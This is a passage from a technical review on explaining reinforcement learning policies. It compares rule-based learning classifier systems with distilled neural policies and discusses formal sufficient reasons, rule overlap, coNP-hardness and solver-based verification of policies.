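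Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, show how much the results of distillation can vary. They trained networks with three common reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) on two Atari games and on LunarLander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. They recorded the networks' actions and trained three kinds of surrogate to copy them: decision trees, logistic regression, which computes a score for each action, and linear regression, which predicts the number of the action and rounds it. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original network's return:

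| Environment | Network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
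| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

The table omits A2C on the Atari games because those networks always took the same action, which any surrogate can copy perfectly. Linear regression failed badly in most cases, partly because action numbers are only labels, so action 7 isn't meaningfully halfway between actions 6 and 8.

A surrogate can achieve a high return without being faithful to the policy it is supposed to explain. For the DQN network on LunarLander, a logistic regression surrogate achieved almost twice the network's return but chose the same action in only 73.0% of states, so anyone using it to predict the network's actions would be wrong in more than a quarter of them.

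The tree agreed with the same network more often, in 78.0% of states, but earned less than half its return. If the tree had an independent 22% chance of disagreeing at each step, it would first depart from the network after four or five steps on average. It might then enter states the network never visited, for which the tree had no training data. VIPER was designed to deal with this problem, but Qian and colleagues trained their surrogates only on states the networks had reached.

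The trees printed in the paper also differ from the ones that produced these returns. Qian and colleagues tested the full trees but pruned the printed ones to a depth of three to make them legible. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, a branch of the printed tree ends in action 7. The network chose another action in 242 of the 76,141 recorded states that reach this point. This error rate of 0.3% is small, but the printed tree does not show in which states the errors occur.

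They also asked 50 people to work out which actions a Ms. Pac-Man tree would take and how much they trusted it. This tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether the tree describes the network. If the tree controlled the agent, following the tree would mean following the agent. Using the tree this way seems reasonable for the Atari games, where trees lost almost none of the return. On LunarLander, replacing the network with a tree would have lowered the return by between 18% and 54%, but replacing the PPO network with logistic regression would have lowered it by only about 1%.

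### Exact rules about learned features

Even if the Ms. Pac-Man tree controlled the agent, a reader could not relate its decisions to the game. The branch ending in action 7 checks whether feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These are three of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and they have no known meaning. The tree also needs this network to run, so its branches are only the last part of the decision procedure.

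XCSF has the same problem when its conditions refer to a neural network's compressed version of an image. Applying such a condition to an image requires all the network's weights, so the guarantee of faithfulness covers the step from the compressed version to the action, but not what the compressed version represents about the image.

A rule with a neural condition matches when a small network's output is high enough, rather than when each input lies in a certain range. Schönberner and colleagues report that such conditions can improve XCSF's performance on multi-step reinforcement learning tasks, as can rules in which a network supplies both the condition and the action.

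A very small neural condition for the multiplexer illustrates the loss of readability. Suppose a rule matches whenever

1.2 × D0 − 0.9 × A1 − 0.9 × A0 + 0.05 × (D1 + D2 + D3) > 0.5

This condition matches the same eight inputs as 001###. For example, 001000 scores 1.2 and matches, while 101111 scores 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.45 and does not. The formula uses all six bits, although D1, D2 and D3 never change whether the rule matches. A reader could discover this by trying all 64 inputs, but that would be impossible with hundreds of input bits and several layers of weights.

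Here the rules shown are still the rules that act, so deploying them does not help. To understand them, the reader needs inputs with a plain meaning. LunarLander has such inputs. For example, one branch of a tree for the PPO network fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than a certain speed and not rotating too fast in one direction. For Atari games, Qian and colleagues suggest using models that connect images with language to produce meaningful features.

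What the guarantee covers would depend on how developers use those models. If a model only labels feature 13 "ghost nearby", the label is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong about what the feature measures. If the model instead outputs whether a ghost is nearby and the rule tests that output, the rule correctly shows what the policy relied on. The output could still be wrong about the screen, but an engineer could check it against the ghosts' positions.

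### Learning a small set from the start

Some systems look for a small set of rules during training and use that same set to make predictions, so they need no separate explanation. SupRB alternates between two steps during training. First, it creates rules around examples that it currently predicts badly and adds them to a pool. Then a genetic algorithm selects a subset of the pool, balancing prediction error against the number of rules. The rules in the pool never change, and only the selected ones make predictions.

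In the comparison with XCSF on four regression datasets, Heider and colleagues let SupRB build a pool of 128 rules and trained each system 64 times per dataset. The table shows average results on test data. An error of 1 is roughly what a model would get by always predicting the average:

| Prediction task | SupRB rules | XCSF rules | SupRB error | XCSF error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 2.7 | 2,253 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
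| Airfoil noise | 26.4 | 962 | 0.190 | 0.115 |
| Concrete strength | 22.3 | 563 | 0.142 | 0.169 |
| Cooling needs of buildings | 12.8 | 1,029 | 0.029 | 0.039 |

SupRB's smaller models had 65% higher error than XCSF on airfoil noise. The difference for concrete strength was not statistically significant. SupRB's advantage on cooling came from a few very bad XCSF runs, as XCSF had the lower median error. SupRB's results varied less between runs on all four datasets, though only barely on power plant output.

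The difference in size is probably exaggerated. Automatic tuning gave XCSF much larger populations than researchers normally recommend, and XCSF kept replacing rules long after its error stopped improving. The counts in the table already exclude rules that never matched a training example, about 10% of each population. More thorough compaction might have removed many more, but Heider and colleagues note that most compaction methods are designed for classification.

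SupRB's rules still take some effort to read. One model for concrete strength has 23 rules, each with eight intervals and a linear formula. That makes 25 numbers per rule and 575 in the whole model. But the inputs have names, and in one rule's formula, more cement raises the predicted strength and more water lowers it, within the ranges the rule covers. An engineer can compare this with what is known about concrete.

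HEROS, which Schönberner and colleagues describe in their survey, also separates the search for rules from the choice of a final set. Its first phase resembles a Michigan system, and its second evolves complete rule sets, balancing accuracy against size. On noisy simulated genetic data, HEROS outperformed ExSTraCS 2.0, an established Michigan system, in some cases with a tenth as many rules. ExSTraCS performed better on three of five multiplexer problems, though HEROS found far smaller sets there too.

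SupRB and HEROS learn from examples with known answers, so these results do not show that they could learn a good policy by trial and error. EVOTER can evolve rule sets for reinforcement learning. Its conditions can multiply inputs by coefficients and compare the results, so a single rule can express, for example, that one distance is more than twice another. In one setting, the first matching rule determines the action, as in PPL-DL. A later version, AERL, adjusts the coefficients with gradients, the method used to train neural networks. This improved accuracy on a breast cancer dataset and shortened training, and the rules AERL produces still determine its decisions.

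## Whether a matching rule is a sufficient reason, and what a computer can check

A reader who sees that a rule matched is likely to take its condition as the reason for the decision. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, recommend this for decision sets, which are unordered sets of IF-THEN rules. It works in their own example, where three rules use the features L and C to decide whether an item belongs to class H:

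- IF L, THEN not H
- IF C, THEN not H
- IF neither L nor C, THEN H

Only the two rules for "not H" can match the same input, and they agree, so any matching rule determines the class. In an LCS, rules often overlap and disagree, and a matching rule's condition can differ considerably from what the decision depended on.

### A formal definition

Let π be the policy, v the current input and S a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision on v if

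for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then π(x) = π(v)

A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is dropped from S. The definition refers only to the actions the policy takes, so it applies equally to an XCS, an ordered list of rules and a neural network.

A program can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features, which are always sufficient, and trying to release them one at a time. If the action can change once a feature is free to vary, the program puts that feature back. This takes n checks for n features. The checks are difficult because each one must cover every input that agrees with v on the features still fixed.

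### Rules that test too much or too little

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an ordered list of rules for a function that is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, or when x3 and x4 are both 1. For the input 1011, the first rule to match is the sixth:

IF x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, THEN 1

The tests on x1 and x2 are unnecessary, because the answer is 1 whenever x3 and x4 are both 1. The program described above would release these two tests and keep the other two. They are there because the list copies the branches of a decision tree that tests x1 and x2 first. A reader might think that x2 = 0 helped to produce the answer, but in this function, changing x2 to 0 can never turn an answer of 0 into 1.

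A rule can also leave out something that mattered. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, use this ordered list:

| Order | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x2 = 1 and x4 = 1 and x6 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 | x1 = 0 and x3 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | x4 = 1 and x6 = 1 | 0 |
| 5 | x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 | 1 |
| 6 | x6 = 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Anything else | 1 |

For the input 010101, rule 2 gives the answer 0. Its condition is not a sufficient reason, because if x1 and x3 were both 1, rule 1 would match first and the answer would be 1. One minimal reason is x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1. These values prevent rule 1 from matching, and if x2 were 0, rule 4 would still give the answer 0. This reason includes x3, which rule 2 does not test, and omits x2, which rule 2 tests. Another minimal reason has four features (x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1), so a minimal reason is not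 always the smallest one.

PPL-DL, the ordered Pittsburgh system that Bishop and colleagues tested, can mislead readers in the same way. The rule it displays is a faithful record of how it chose the action, but the features in that rule may not be the ones that determined the choice.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how much of such explanations is unnecessary. For each decision by an ordered list, they took the tests in the matching rule and added one failed test from each earlier rule, as a careful person might. A program then removed tests until the reason was minimal. On the most affected datasets, it removed about half of the tests on average. For decision trees from a commercial package, it removed about 60%. Some explanations were 80% to 100% redundant.

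### More than one reason

The multiplexer input 001100 has two minimal reasons, as Marques-Silva and Huang's work on relevance implies. An XCS population could contain an accurate rule for each, 001### → 1 and 0#11## → 1. Someone who saw only the first rule would conclude that A0 had to be 0, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that A0 made no difference but that D1 had to be 1. In fact, both reasons include A1 and D0, and either A0 or D1 is enough to complete a reason.

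The condition 0#11## is a sufficient reason for the answer 1, even though the ideal rule set does not contain the rule 0#11## → 1. If A0 changes to 1, the rule 01#1## → 1 matches instead and the answer stays the same. A sufficient reason can thus depend on several rules without appearing in any of them, and it cannot be found from the match set for one input.

In Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments with ordered lists, most decisions had only one minimal reason, but on some datasets the average was as high as 22.7.

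### When rules call for different actions

A rule's condition alone does not guarantee the action if other rules can outvote the rule, as L2 and R1 together outvoted L1 in the earlier example.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) studies when a person can safely use a matching rule as the reason for an outcome. The main obstacle is negative overlap, which occurs when two rules with different outcomes can match the same input. If a rule tests for exact values and has no negative overlap with any other rule, the features it tests form a sufficient reason. If a rule without negative overlap tests ranges, it gives a stronger guarantee, because its outcome is certain for every value within those ranges.

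The reason may still not be minimal, because the rule may contain redundant tests. If everyone with a salary is at least 18, a rule that requires a salary does not also need to require an age over 10. A test is also redundant if removing it would add only inputs that other rules with the same outcome already cover. A rule's features form a minimal reason if the rule has no redundant tests, every input matches at least one rule, and rules with different outcomes never match the same input.

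Siala and colleagues look for negative overlap with a solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. For each pair of rules with different outcomes, the solver searches for an input that satisfies both rules' conditions and any known facts about the data. It finds none if, for example, one rule requires a weight above 90 and the other a weight below 85.

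They applied these checks to models from four toolkits, with a limit of one hour per model. Orange learns unordered rules and Boomer learns rules that vote. The other two, scikit-learn and Interpretable AI, learn decision trees, in which each branch counts as a rule. The last column covers tests that are redundant because of other rules:

| Toolkit | Models | Average number of rules | Pairs with different outcomes that overlap | Models with such redundant tests |
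|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 127 | 175 | 50% | 13 |
| Boomer | 180 | 97 | 99% | 20 |
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 196 | 35 | None | 175 |
| Interpretable AI, classification trees | 177 | 17 | None | 135 |

Trees have no overlap because each input follows exactly one branch, but most of these trees had redundant tests. The checks exceeded the time limit on 12 of the Orange models, 16 of the Boomer models and 21 of the scikit-learn trees. Siala and colleagues note that overlap is expected in Boomer because Boomer gains its accuracy by combining many conflicting rules.

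They also examined Anchors, a post-hoc method that explains a model's individual predictions with rules. For a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, Anchors produced 597 rules. Among them were 3,212 negatively overlapping pairs, in which the two rules give different outcomes but can match the same input. The network gives only one answer for each input, so at least one rule in a pair must be wrong about any input that both match. A user who treated the rules as guarantees would therefore be mistaken about some inputs, although only 3.6% of the pairs with different outcomes overlapped, and Anchors is designed to find rules that hold with high probability, not certainty.

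### Why XCS rules overlap by design

Because XCS learns the value of every action, it needs matching rules for different actions in the same state. In the ideal set for the 6-bit multiplexer, 8 of the 64 possible pairs of rules with different actions overlap. These overlaps are harmless because one rule in each pair predicts a reward of 1000 and the other predicts 0.

UCS has less need for such pairs because, as Bull explains, it keeps only rules that lead to high payoff. Its inaccurate rules can still overlap negatively.

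In XCS, these overlapping pairs actually determine the choice. Suppose at least one rule for left and one for right match the current state. Multiplying out the two weighted averages shows that XCS prefers left exactly when

Σᵢ Σⱼ FᵢFⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ) > 0

The index i runs over the matching rules for left, and j over those for right. Each term compares two rules that match the same state but have different actions. In the earlier example, the term for L1 and R1 is 0.8 × 0.3 × (900 − 700) = 48, and the term for L2 and R1 is 0.6 × 0.3 × (300 − 700) = −72. The total is −24, so the agent goes right.

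This formula gives a quick test of whether a rule's condition guarantees its action. The test covers the rule and every other rule that can match at the same time. If all of these rules with the same action predict more reward than all of those with other actions, every term is positive wherever the rule matches, and XCS always takes that action. The multiplexer rule 001### → 1 passes because its only overlapping competitor predicts 0. L1 fails because L2 predicts less than R1.

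A program could run this test on thousands of rules in seconds. But a rule that fails the test may still guarantee its action, for example because the two rules that cause the failure never match in the same state. To find out whether it does, the program has to consider which combinations of rules can match together, and there may be a vast number.

### How hard an exact check can be

Checking whether the chosen features are a sufficient reason is a yes-or-no problem. A "no" always has a short proof, which is one input that agrees with v on those features but leads to a different action. Problems with this property form the class coNP, and the hardest of them are called coNP-complete. No known method solves coNP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists.

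Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no fast general method can find a minimal reason for an ordered rule list unless P = NP. They show that unordered rule sets are hard too, even when the rules never give conflicting answers. Fast methods do exist for a single decision tree. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) warn developers that some explanations are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees, though rule sets may seem appealing for their simplicity.

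*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that combine the votes of several smaller ones. Checking a sufficient reason is fast for one decision tree or one linear model. It is coNP-complete for a collection of voting trees, even if each tree has a small fixed size, and for just two linear models voting together. It is also coNP-complete for a single neural network, so in the worst case a large collection of simple voting parts is in the same complexity class as a network.

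Bassan and colleagues' method takes roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m end points each. With 8 end points per tree, 3 trees need about 500 steps, but 100 trees would need about 10⁹⁰. This suggests that an LCS with a few rules would be easier to check than one with hundreds.

### A proof for XCS

XCS compares weighted averages, which differ from the votes that Bassan and colleagues analyze. No published proof appears to cover this case, so the derivation here is new, though it follows the pattern of Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's proofs.

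It starts from a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of terms joined by OR, where each term joins simple tests by AND. The function from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's example has this form, with the terms "x1 and x2" and "x3 and x4". To turn such a formula into an XCS population:

1. Make each term into a rule for action 1 that predicts 1000.
2. Add one rule for action 0 that matches everything and predicts 500.
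3. Give every rule a fitness of 1.

For the example, this produces three rules:

| Rule | Predicted reward |
|---|---|
| 11## → 1 | 1000 |
| ##11 → 1 | 1000 |
| #### → 0 | 500 |

If the formula is true of an input, at least one rule for action 1 matches. All of those rules predict 1000, so the value of action 1 is 1000 and XCS chooses it over action 0. If the formula is false, only the rule for action 0 matches, and XCS chooses action 0. The population therefore computes the formula exactly.

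Deciding whether a formula of this kind is true for every input is a well-known coNP-complete problem. A procedure that checks sufficient reasons for XCS could solve it. XCS chooses action 1 on any input that satisfies one of the terms, and the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that choice exactly when XCS chooses 1 on every input, which means that the formula is always true. Checking sufficient reasons for XCS is therefore at least as hard as this problem. It is also in coNP, because running XCS on a counterexample once confirms it, so it is coNP-complete.

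Some versions of XCS require a matching rule for every action. The proof still works if we add a rule for action 1 that matches everything, predicts 0 and has a fitness of 1, and lower the prediction for action 0 from 500 to 400. When a term is true, the value of action 1 is at least (1000 + 0)/2 = 500, which is more than 400, so the system still chooses action 1.

The three-rule population also shows how little a winning rule can explain. For the input 1010, XCS outputs 0, and the only matching rule is #### → 0, which tests none of the bits. The minimal reason is x2 = 0 and x4 = 0, since these values prevent both other rules from matching. A reader could find it only by examining the rules that did not match. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of rule sets that describe only one class, because explaining the other class requires negating every rule.

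The proof concerns the hardest populations that XCS could hold, not those it usually learns. For example, XCS would be unlikely to keep #### → 0 here, because action 0 gets a reward of 1000 on some inputs and 0 on others, so the rule's error would be large.

### Why solvers often succeed anyway

A problem that is provably hard in the worst case may still be quick to solve for the models people build. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one common type of optimization problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

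Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 ordered lists on 72 datasets. The lists had 6 to 2,055 rules, a range that includes most of the LCS populations described earlier. The largest logical formula had 15,340 variables and almost 4 million clauses. On a laptop, the solver found every minimal reason for every case in every dataset within the 30-minute limit per list. In their later experiments, checking one explanation for redundancy took a small fraction of a second.

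An XCS population is harder to encode because the solver has to handle arithmetic as well as logic. Boosted trees, which add up numerical scores from many small trees, are a close precedent. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how researchers compute minimal reasons for such a model by translating it into formulas with sums and inequalities.

The pairwise formula for XCS allows a similar translation. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each pair of rules with different actions that can match the same state, and the preferred action depends on a weighted sum of these variables. A population of 1,500 rules divided equally between two actions has at most 750 × 750 = 562,500 such pairs. This applies when each rule has a fixed prediction, but the arithmetic would be more complicated in XCSF, where predictions depend on the state.

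No published experiment appears to have run these checks on a trained XCS, so the results for ordered lists are encouraging but indirect evidence. In Siala and colleagues' experiments, solvers sometimes ran out of time, even on models with around a hundred rules.

### Questions about a population nobody reads

If the checks are fast enough, an engineer can get exact answers about a population that is too large to read.

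**Does every input match at least one rule?** One solver call can check this by searching for an input that makes every condition false. It either finds such a gap or proves that there are none. In PPL-DL and PPL-ST, a gap leaves the agent without an action. In XCS, a gap can change the policy, because XCS creates new rules by covering and, as *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) explains, may delete others to make room. If developers leave covering on after training, the agent will act on untested rules, and a copy of the old population will no longer describe the agent exactly. For XCS, the engineer should also search for gaps separately for each action, because an action with no matching rule has no estimated value.

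An engineer at a plastics factory might want to confirm that a control policy never raises the pressure while a temperature reading is above its safe limit. A solver can search for a state where the reading is too high and raising the pressure has the highest predicted value. If it finds one, the engineer can look up the matching rules and see which predictions caused the problem. If it proves that no such state exists, the result covers every state with the reading above its limit, whereas a random sample could miss a violation.

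A solver can check whether a compacted population always chooses the same action as the original by searching for a state where the two choose differently. Vidal and Ferry list compressing models without altering their behavior among the tasks that suit solvers. If the solver proves that no such state exists, people can read the smaller set as an exact account of what the original agent does, without putting the smaller set in control. If it finds one, the developers can restore a deleted rule and try again.

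This last check has to compare the actions themselves. Siala and colleagues call a rule redundant if other rules with the same outcome cover all its inputs. Removing such a rule is harmless when no rules overlap negatively, but it may not be harmless in XCS. If L1 matches in every state where L2 does, L2 is redundant by their definition, because both rules have the action left. But deleting L2 still changes the agent's action.

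Small problems do not need a solver, because a program can run the policy in all 53 cells of the 8 × 8 FrozenLake grid, or on all of the roughly one million inputs of a 20-bit multiplexer. A solver becomes useful when there are too many states to try, as in Crafter, which has 104 editable features.

All three questions concern single decisions. To check whether the agent eventually reaches its goal, the solver would also need an accurate model of how the environment responds to each action. In the compaction experiment on FrozenLake, small changes in single decisions sometimes had a large effect on the route.

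### The same questions about a neural policy

An engineer can ask a solver the same questions about a neural policy. Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so a solver can treat each unit as a choice between two simple formulas, much as it treats each rule as matching or not. Vidal and Ferry's survey includes checks for robustness, meaning that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's decision.

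A proof about a network is as exact and general as a rule. If a solver proves that a network answers 1 whenever A1 = 0, A0 = 0 and D0 = 1, the proven statement is true of the network and covers the same eight inputs as the rule 001### → 1. Sufficient reasons therefore explain neural policies with a guarantee about every input they cover, which attribution scores do not provide.

Bassan and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that rules are always easier to check, because a single network and a large collection of voting trees fall into the same class. Running times would depend on the size and structure of the models. A fair test would involve training an XCS and a network to the same performance on the same task, then timing a solver on identical questions about both. No such comparison appears to have been published.

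Rules are easier to repair than a network once the solver finds a problem. In an XCS, the engineer can trace the bad action to a few matching rules, change or delete one, and run the check again. The repair may have side effects in other states, but the solver can search for those too. In a network, a bad action usually depends on many weights that also affect other decisions, so the engineer would probably have to retrain it.

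For either kind of policy, the engineer can only check properties that can be stated clearly in terms of the inputs. "Never raise the pressure when the reading is above the limit" is easy to write as a formula if the reading is one of the inputs, but "never walk toward a ghost" is much harder to express in terms of pixels.

### Someone has to choose the questions

A solver checks only the properties people specify. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a doctor who relied on a solver instead of reading the rules would have to suspect a problem with asthma before checking for it. The doctor might instead check whether the model ever assigned a lower risk to older patients, receive a proof that it did not, and approve the model.

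An engineer also has to specify for the solver which inputs are possible. Siala and colleagues give the example of a constraint that unemployed people cannot have a salary above $50,000. Without such constraints, the solver may report failures in situations that never occur. But if the engineer adds a constraint that is not always true, the solver may miss a real failure and still produce a valid proof.

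A program could avoid some of this dependence by listing every minimal reason instead of waiting for questions. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva did this for their 360 ordered rule lists, none of which had more than 2,055 rules. They found between 16 and 72,838 minimal reasons per dataset, so the complete list of reasons can be much longer than the rule list it explains.
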